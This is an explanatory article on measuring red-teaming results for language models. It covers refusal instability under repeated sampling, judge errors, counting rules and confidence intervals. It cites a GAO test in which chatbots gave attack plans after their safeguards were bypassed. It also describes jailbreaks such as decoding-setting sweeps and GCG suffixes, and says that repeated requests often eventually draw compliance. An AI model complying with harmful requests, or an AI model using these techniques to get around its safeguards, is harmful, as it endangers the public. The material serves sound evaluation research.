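# Telling One-Off Anomalies from Stable Failures in Red-Teaming of Language Models

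## What one response can and cannot show

Red-teaming a language model means testing it by trying to make it misbehave. Some testers write inputs by hand, and others use programs that write and send them. Usually they try to get something that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. An input written for this purpose is called an adversarial prompt, and the model being tested is called the target model.

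A tester who sees one harmful-looking answer cannot tell from it whether the model answers that request harmfully half the time or once in a thousand times, or whether an expert would find nothing usable in the answer. A stable failure recurs at a substantial, measured rate when the tester repeats and rewords the prompt. A one-off anomaly rarely recurs, disappears after a small rewording, or turns out to be a scoring mistake. Confusing the two can leave a stable failure in the product, or lead a developer to retrain against an anomaly and be unable to tell whether the fix worked, because the failure would probably not have come back anyway.

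Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, are a recent public example. In spring 2026, its investigators tried to get attack plans from four popular chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, all four produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The prompts set off each platform's safeguards, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the output through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The investigators ran the experiment once with each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), which limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

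### How a model produces a response

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. The model takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software turns these scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

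In ordinary use the decoder picks each token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. Temperature controls how random the pick is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant reply, and the refusal token scores 3 points higher. The compliant token then has a probability of 4.7% at temperature 1, 0.25% at 0.5, and 18% at 2. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so in this example the model always refuses. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so an unlikely pick near the start can change the rest of the answer.

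A response is therefore one draw, or generation, from a distribution of possible responses. The tester wants to know the failure probability, p, which is the chance that one generation from a given prompt, under fixed settings, is a true failure. Nobody can observe p directly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites evidence that models often alternate between refusing and complying when they receive the same harmful prompt repeatedly, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

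The random picks come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose whole output depends on a starting number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal stress that fixing the seed, weights, input, decoder and numerical environment also fixes the response. A seed is therefore useful for replaying a failure, but not for finding out how often it happens, since the seed selects one draw without changing the distribution. Twenty runs with the same seed count as at most one draw when estimating the failure rate.

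Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model fully repeatable either. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the cause to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the result, and in fast serving software, that order depends on how many requests are being processed together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this change can reverse their order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and the outputs differed. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly disappeared.

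How much variation between runs matters for safety testing depends on whether the tester compares texts or verdicts, since two answers can differ in wording and both be refusals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured the gap between the share of harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that a model refused, and running the same test again moved that gap by 1 to 6 percentage points. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request and gives repeatable output even above temperature zero, but runs about 34% slower on average. A tester using a company's public chatbot usually has no such control.

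At temperature zero, greedy decoding pushes the failure probability p close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, so a few runs are enough to show what the model does at that setting. But those runs are weak evidence about a product that samples at temperature 1, where the same prompt might fail one time in twenty.

### The judge and the attack success rate

A judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes a response and the original request and returns 0 or 1. They distinguish it from the true criterion of success, which one can picture as an expert ruling on whether the response breaks the company's policy. Testers want to know whether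 a response meets the true criterion, but they usually have only the judge's output.

Most quantitative red-teaming produces an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the ASR is a share of requests, not attempts. If a tester sends 100 harmful requests ten times each, they get 1,000 verdicts and need a rule for turning each group of ten into a single yes or no before they can calculate the ASR.

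### Three ways a finding can be a one-off

A failure can be rare. The prompt does draw harmful answers from the model, but the probability p of getting one is perhaps 0.002, and the tester happened to see one. Only repeating the identical prompt under identical settings will show that the failure is rare.

A failure can also depend on exact wording, and its probability p may be high for one prompt but close to zero for a paraphrase. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4-series models, found that refusals changed under small rewordings that kept the meaning, and it recommends testing a set of prompts close to the original. Repeating only the original prompt would not reveal this dependence, because a prompt that fails nine times in ten looks stable even if every paraphrase gets a refusal. Anyone who copies the wording can still trigger the failure, but the developer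 needs to know how the model handles the same request in other wordings.

Finally, the judge may have misclassified a harmless answer as a failure. Zhang and colleagues report that one widely used type of yes-or-no judge flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless plain-text prompts, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found incoherent text among the responses that its scoring procedures could credit as successes. Sampling more responses does not fix this, because a judge that misclassifies a certain kind of answer will tend to do so again.

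### What a single failure proves

If the scoring was right, one failure proves that the target model can produce that output from that prompt under those settings, so p is greater than zero. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from red-teaming used for measurement. An existence proof is often all that a tester needs. For example, if a developer has claimed that a model never gives out a certain kind of information, one verified counterexample disproves the claim.

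One response doesn't show how often the failure happens, or how widely it occurs across other wordings, requests and models. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports an exchange in which one of the companies and GAO talked past each other on this point. The company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and said that a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO answered that the investigators had obtained the information they were after, so the safeguards had not worked. Both could be right, because the company was describing how often the safeguards worked and Walsh was saying that they had failed in this test. (The three thirds leave almost no room for harmful answers, so either the fractions are rough or the company counted as benign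 some answers that GAO was able to use.) Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, and the test cannot rank them because it ran each platform only once and split the platforms between two scenarios.

A single failure is poor evidence of how often a prompt fails. Suppose a tester sends 500 different prompts once each. Unknown to the tester, 490 of them produce a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the other 10 do so half the time. On average, the first group will produce 4.9 harmful answers and the second will produce 5, so any particular harmful answer is about equally likely to have come from either group. The tester then sends each failing prompt once more. If a prompt fails again, the probability that it belongs to the group that fails half the time rises to about 98%. If it doesn't fail again, that probability is still about one in three, so a single clean repeat is a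 bad reason to stop investigating the prompt.

The same example shows why an estimate of p should include only responses generated after the one that started the investigation. The tester picked the prompt because that response was a failure, so the failure was certain to be in the data.

A low rate of harmful answers can still pose a high risk if someone sends the prompt many times. If p is 0.001, a person who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An automated attacker may be able to do that with little effort.

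### Turning several generations into one verdict

The rule that makes one verdict out of k generations is the counting rule, and three are common besides the single attempt.

Under any-of-k, the request counts as failed if at least one of the k generations fails. Each generation is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all k are harmless with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the request counts as failed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Under all-of-k, every generation must fail, which happens with probability pᵏ. A majority rule requires more than half of them to fail. The probability of this is the sum of C(k, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ over every j greater than k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j generations out of k. This probability is at least the all-of-k probability and at most the any-of-k probability.

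| p | k | Any-of-k | Majority | All-of-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.096 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.634 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.651 | 0.00015 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.99997 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.377 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.460 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

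With one generation the rules coincide. With ten they are already far apart: a prompt that fails one time in ten gets a failed verdict 65% of the time under any-of-10 and one time in ten billion under all-of-10. The model is the same in both cases. (The majority figures for p = 0.5 fall short of one half because an even split, such as five against five, is not a majority.)

Large values of k also hide useful differences between prompts. Under any-of-100, prompts with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 both fail practically every time. Under all-of-100, even a prompt that fails 95% of the time passes as safe in more than 99 cases out of 100. Any-of-k is a good way to find out whether a failure can happen, and all-of-k is a strict test of whether it nearly always happens. Neither measures p well, so a tester who wants to measure it should record the count, such as 3 failures out of 20, and decide on a verdict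 later.

### How many generations are enough

The any-of-k formula can be solved for n, the number of generations needed to catch a failure that occurs with frequency p. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. A failure that happens half the time requires 5 generations, and one with p = 10% requires 29. The number rises to 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in frequency requires about ten times as many generations.

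Often the tester repeats a suspicious prompt and sees no further failure. If n generations produce zero failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Three hundred clean generations put the limit at about 1%, and twenty put it at about 15% (13.9% without the approximation). The approximation is too crude for very few generations, but the exact calculation still works. It gives a limit of 45% after five refusals in a row, so a tester who closes the case after five more tries has ruled out very little.

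When some generations fail and others do not, the tester needs a range around the observed share. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, behaves badly with small samples. For 3 failures in 20 it gives a range from −0.6% to 30.6%, and a negative probability is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of generations and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

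centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 failures in 20, p̂ is 0.15 and z²/n is 0.192. The centre is (0.15 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.206. The square root is 0.0937, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0937/1.192 = 0.154. The interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. Its centre is above the observed 15% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards one half.

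Three failures in 20 generations are enough to show that the failure is more common than one in a thousand, but too few to distinguish a rate of one in fifteen from one in three. With 30 failures in 200, the same observed rate, the interval narrows to between 10.7% and 20.6%. Because ten times as many generations make the interval only roughly three times narrower, it helps to decide beforehand how precise the answer has to be.

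### What the formulas assume

All of these calculations treat the generations as independent draws with the same p. This requires starting each generation in a fresh conversation with a new random draw and keeping the model version, hidden instructions, temperature, length limit and judge the same.

Commercial products can break these conditions without the tester noticing. A provider may update the model halfway through, or a memory feature may carry one conversation into the next. In GAO's tests, the platforms' safeguards included removing information and suspending accounts, so a later attempt may not have faced the same system as an earlier one. The software that runs the model can also affect results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites an experiment by Pape and colleagues in which changing only this software, with identical weights and prompts, shifted the jailbreak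 success rate by 8.9 percentage points.

Length limits are easy to overlook. In one of Verma's experiments, a model scored 93.18% on a mathematics test with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 0.08% with a limit of eight, because the shorter limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer. In red-teaming, too short a limit would cut off responses before the harmful part and make the target model look safer than it is.

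When draws are not independent, a sample carries less information than its size suggests. Twenty generations with the same seed and settings carry about as much information as one, so a Wilson interval computed with n = 20 will be far too narrow. Pooling different wordings causes a similar problem, because failures tend to cluster in some wordings. Ten generations from each of ten wordings are therefore not equivalent to a hundred independent draws, and the tester should record the results for each wording separately.

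## Asking 876 harmful requests twenty times each

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026) measures how often a model's response to a harmful request changes when a tester repeats the request. After removing duplicates, Larsen had 491 requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two public collections. Larsen sent them, with no added text to get around safety training, to four open models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each. That makes 20 generations per request for each model, and 70,080 in all.

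A judge model labeled every response as refuse, partial (limited information with caveats or warnings) or comply. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all four models. Llama 3.1 70B also judged two of them, and Larsen used the Llama 70B labels for a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, including the sample-size results below.

Larsen reports two main measures. The flip rate is the share of requests that received at least two different labels. The Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's generations that received its most common label:

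stability index = max(refuse, partial, comply) / 20

A request with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones scores 0.7. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree. The index measures only consistency, so a request that gets a harmful answer all 20 times scores 1, the same as one the model always refuses. Gemma had the highest average index of the four models, 0.965, and the lowest refusal rate.

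### How often the label changed

Over all 20 generations, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. The other columns show the flip rate at one temperature, where only the seed varied.

| Model | All 20 generations | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
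| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Flip rates rose with temperature, though Qwen 3's levelled off above a temperature of 0.3. The rates across all 20 generations are higher partly because they cover four times as many generations. If a request gets an unusual label 5% of the time, it has a 23% chance of flipping in five generations and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of generations per request.

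A higher flip rate does not necessarily mean more harmful answers. Larsen found the lowest share of compliant answers, 3.0%, at temperature 1, and suggests that responses there may be too incoherent to answer the request. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found the opposite for a small Google model, Gemma 3n E4B, whose failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater counted failures to refuse as well as explicitly harmful answers, so the results may differ because the two studies defined failure differently.

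Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind, of which 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 self-harm requests. Larsen attributes this to the models having no clear line on whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful. The category figures imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but Larsen's overall rate for Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of 876, gives only 125. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between copyright and the other categories. A test set's overall flip rate will therefore depend heavily on how many copyright requests it contains.

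The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. With three labels, 24.9% of requests flipped, averaged over the four models. The rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. The last figure is the most relevant for most red-teaming, because it covers only requests that the model fully answered in some runs but not in others. More than half of the flips under three labels were between refusals and partial answers.

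### How well a few generations match the majority

Larsen also tested how many generations a tester needs, using Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen treated each request's most common label across all 20 generations as the ground truth, then repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of those generations and checked whether its most common label matched. In a second version, Larsen kept the temperature fixed and compared the sample's label with the most common label across the five seeds.

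| Generations | All temperatures | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

The 100% figures are guaranteed, because those samples contain every generation used to set the standard they are compared with. Based on these results, Larsen recommends at least three generations per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. In the revised version, the recommended number also depends on temperature, with one generation at zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

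These percentages are high partly because 68% of the requests received the same label all 20 times under the judge that Larsen used here, so a sample of any size matches the majority label. All of the errors come from the other 32%. For those requests, one generation gives the majority label about 77% of the time, three give it 85% of the time, and ten give it 93% of the time. A tester who is repeating a suspicious prompt is usually dealing with a request whose label varies.

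The samples are also drawn from the same generations they are compared against, which inflates the agreement. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse a request or comply with it. The majority of three generations drawn from a set of five will match the set's majority 81% of the time, because the three make up more than half of the set. The majority of three new generations would match it only 50% of the time.

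### Why three generations can miss a real failure

For a red-teamer, the larger problem is that a majority label hides minority failures. A request that gets 17 refusals and 3 harmful answers is labeled refuse. If a tester samples three responses and all are refusals, Larsen's method counts the result as correct because it matches that label. One of Larsen's examples received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones. Its majority label is partial, although the model fully complied 40% of the time.

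Three generations are good at separating prompts that nearly always fail from prompts that nearly always get a refusal, but poor at identifying prompts that fall in between. If a prompt's failure rate p is 5%, all three generations will miss the failure 86% of the time, and 61% of the time if p is 15%. Larsen's recommendation is reasonable for someone who wants to know a model's usual response, but it doesn't justify dismissing a harmful answer that has already appeared.

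Twenty generations are also a small sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models, including two of Larsen's. With one response per request at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, went from 1.0% to 27.1%. The exact percentages depend on a very accurate judge, because with 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of safe requests as failures. Still, 20 clean generations cannot establish that a request is safe.

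Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared small samples with larger ones without the overlap in Larsen's method. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small models, generating five responses per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, though the verdicts on individual prompts changed much more. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the five-response run, 790 failed at least once in the 150-response run. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 did.

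Some of these hidden failures may be scoring errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand will flag 14% of harmless prompts at least once in 150 generations, which is close to Qwen's 16%. Gemma's 3.8% suggests that the judge wrongly flagged far fewer of that model's responses, but the error rate could differ for Qwen.

In the same experiment, 771 prompts produced at least one failure in Qwen's first five generations, and 764 of them failed again in the longer run. For Gemma, 76 of 84 did. The remaining eight Gemma prompts are good candidates for one-off anomalies, because 150 clean generations put p below about 2%. A failure that recurs at least once in 150 generations may still be rare, so a tester also needs to know how many times it recurred.

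These results also help explain a claim in Broadwater's earlier paper, which tested GPT-4o and three open models, that failure estimates rise with more samples and settle only after about 20 to 50 generations per prompt. The average failure rate across many prompts should not rise systematically with more sampling, and in the later experiment it did not. The number of prompts that have failed at least once does rise. A few generations for each of thousands of prompts can therefore measure a model's overall failure rate quite well but give little information about any one prompt.

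A tester with a limited budget can focus the extra generations on the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple model to rank the prompts that had passed all five generations, using the prompts' text and the failures seen elsewhere in the set. For Qwen, the top tenth of that ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well.

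### How quickly a repeated request succeeds

Larsen also estimated how many times an attacker would have to ask before getting a compliant answer. The estimate covers only the 454 of 3,504 model-request combinations (13%) in which the model complied at least once in 20 generations. Among these, the median was two attempts, and 69% took five or fewer.

Leaving out requests that produced no compliant answer makes attacks look quicker than they are. A request with p = 1% has only an 18% chance of producing a compliant answer in 20 generations, so most such requests are excluded. Any that are included have an observed rate of at least one in 20, which gives an estimated wait of 20 attempts or fewer, when the true average is 100. The median of two attempts describes only requests that produced a compliant answer within 20 generations, so a tester shouldn't apply it to harmful requests in general.

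In about 55 of the 454 combinations, the failure was very stable, with the model complying all 20 times. This estimate comes from subtracting the combinations in which the model complied on some generations but not on others. There were about 400 of these, based on the 11.4% flip rate with partial answers counted as refusals.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, the models Larsen tested did not always give the same response to the same request. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

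The likely cause is again rounding, whose effect depends on the batch of requests that a server processes together. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the main cause is changing server load, which changes the batch size. A common explanation before then was that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

An experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* supports this explanation. Running each text alone a second time changed none of the model's 32,640 token choices. Running the same texts in a batch of 32 changed 62 of them (0.19%), and in every case the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, 43% of 300-token answers would change somewhere. Most of these changes would affect only the wording, which fits Larsen's finding that Qwen's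 texts usually differed between runs while only 9.2% of its requests changed label.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 are therefore poor substitutes for random draws. In the same experiment, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the software was switching between a few fixed ways of doing the calculation. A hundred repeats might therefore produce only a few different outcomes, and which ones could depend on how busy the server was. A quick check for repeatability can also mislead, because batching made no difference to 512-token texts at any batch size tested, but did affect 384-token texts at some sizes.

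Using 32-bit arithmetic eliminated this variation in that experiment, but it needs roughly twice the memory and computing power. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast calculation and adds a check. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the system regenerates tokens that fail this check, and the extra computation depends on how much of the traffic needs repeatable output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tried training the model to separate its top two scores more clearly. This reduced the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

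Fixing the seed does not solve the problem above temperature 0 either. Larsen used vLLM, a common program for running models. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that vLLM's seeded sampling is not exactly repeatable when requests share a batch, so rerunning Larsen's experiment with the same seeds might produce somewhat different responses.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge

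Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than the tested model. Larsen checked whether the judge gave the same label to all five responses when they were identical. The labels differed on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were also sampled randomly.

At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore judge errors. If the judge was equally inconsistent on requests whose responses varied, its errors would account for about 50 of the 81, though varying responses may be easier or harder to label. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. Measuring a judge's consistency on one model's responses is therefore not enough to predict its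 consistency on another's.

The two judges also disagreed with each other. They gave the same label to 89.1% of the roughly 35,000 responses that both judged, but most of these were refusals. At least one judge labelled 3,453 responses as compliant, but both did so for only 1,417 (41%). When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may come from removing real variation in borderline answers, which are the hardest to label.

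### Larger and newer models

Larsen tested small models, so it is unclear whether larger ones behave the same way. Research from 2026 suggests that frontier models' verdicts are also consistent on most requests and vary on a minority. However, the studies that repeated identical requests to these models mostly used milder requests than Larsen's.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four frontier models to write misleading rebuttals to claims, such as personal attacks. Each model received 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt, five times each at temperature 1. GPT-5.5 had a flip rate of about 7.5%, meaning that it refused some but not all of the five times for that share of combinations. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 flipped even less often, because they almost never refused. Larsen's models had flip rates of 12.6% to 23.6% at the same temperature and number of generations, but with three labels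 instead of two.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of benchmark prompts to six production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then repeated each refused prompt four more times, except those in the openly harmful category. Of 4,518 refusals, 399 (about 9%) led to a mixture of refusals and other responses. Most refusals were therefore stable, but a single refusal did not guarantee that the model would refuse the same prompt again.

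Jordan also found that the generations used to select a prompt can be misleading. The models complied with the mixed prompts 42.3% of the time during selection, but only 23.1% of the time when Jordan asked again. Averages over a whole set of requests were much steadier. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions calling for negative opinions about institutions, ten times each, and later repeated the measurement. No model's average compliance rate changed by more than 2.1 percentage points.

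In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) included clearly harmful requests but asked each one in three different wordings instead of repeating it exactly. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 were consistent 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 75%. These figures mix the effect of rewording with random variation. Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. But with three responses, the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design would have missed most requests whose true rate was in that range.

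Commercial models can vary even at supposedly deterministic settings. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes tests in which researchers repeatedly asked models to score a pseudoscientific statement. At such settings, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, though with so few runs the difference between rounds could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistent, but its answer depended on how the researchers accessed it. It refused all 15 times on the web, while the same version gave the same score every time through the developer interface.

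## Comparing one attempt with 392: how the counting rule changes the result

Attack success rates, like flip rates, depend on how many generations each request gets. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They concluded that their attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that, in this comparison, generation exploitation had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while GCG had one.

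### How the two attacks got their scores

Both attacks are jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and alters how the decoder picks tokens. Huang's team used 49 settings, which varied the temperature and how many of the most likely tokens the decoder could choose from. They sampled eight responses at each setting, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the response it rated most harmful, and a separate judge decided whether that response was a success. When Chouldechova and colleagues had the judge evaluate every response instead, the success rate rose only modestly, so they treat the 89% as the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded.

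GCG adds a string of characters to the request and uses the model's weights to improve the string over 500 steps. Huang's team then sampled and judged one response to each final prompt.

If a request draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one. If every request had the same failure probability p, a p of just 0.56% would produce an 89% success rate under any-of-392. Matching GCG's 31% would require a p of 31% with one attempt but only about 0.1% with 392. Real requests differ in p, so these figures are not estimates for Llama 2, but they show that an 89% success rate is possible even when a typical response is very unlikely to be harmful.

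One could object that GCG's single response comes at the end of a long search. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the main part of GCG's computation at 256,000 forward passes, or runs of the text through the model, per request. Generating a token takes one forward pass, so 392 responses of 500 tokens each would take 196,000 passes. The two attacks may therefore have used similar amounts of computing.

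The two success rates aren't comparable even though the budgets are similar, because GCG was scored only on its last prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that takes 392 of the 500 prompts GCG builds along the way and counts a success if any of them works. Until someone runs that test, generation exploitation could still be the better attack.

### When two success rates are comparable

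Chouldechova and colleagues describe the problem with two terms from statistics. An estimate is a number calculated from data, such as 31 successes in 100 requests. An estimand is the quantity the estimate is meant to approximate, such as the chance that GCG would succeed on a new request of the same kind. When researchers compare two success rates to decide which attack is stronger or which model is safer, they are making a claim about the estimands.

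The quantity that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates depends on what counts as a success, which requests the tester cares about, what the attacker knows and controls, and how the tester combines several responses into one verdict. Changing any of these changes the quantity, even if the result is still called an ASR.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one. If both figures are three-year survival rates, they are evidence that the new treatment works better. But if the 65% is a two-year rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the comparison is meaningless, however many patients took part. More data wouldn't have fixed the comparison between the two attacks either. With 100 requests per attack, the Wilson intervals would run from 81% to 94% for generation exploitation and from 23%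 to 41% for GCG, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

The paper gives two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the estimands to be quantities that it makes sense to compare for the claim in question. An any-of-392 rate and a single-attempt rate fail this condition if the claim is that one attack is more effective. Two rates with the same counting rule can fail it too. A model may seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the test writers made the adult-content requests milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests reflected what people actually send to the model.

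The other condition is measurement validity, which requires that the calculated rates accurately measure the estimands. Judge errors or a poor choice of requests can violate it. A 2024 study by Junjie Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for jailbreaks on political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten political requests against those rules. They found that complying with one request would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked only whether the model could do something, so a model could say yes without producing any campaign material. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence that the models were unsafe.

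### Separating the settings from the number of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues also wanted to know how much of generation exploitation's success came from its settings and how much from its many attempts. They sent the 100 requests collected by Huang's team to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using the same 49 settings as the original study. They sampled 49 responses per request at each setting, or about 240,000 per model, and added runs at temperatures of 1.5 and 2 because the original study had stopped at 1. They could then calculate both a single-attempt rate and an any-of-49 rate for each setting.

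For the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose and as the decoder had more tokens to choose from. This partly contradicts Huang's team, who reported that some settings make a model more vulnerable on a single attempt. The evidence from the 7B model is less clear because its single-attempt rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

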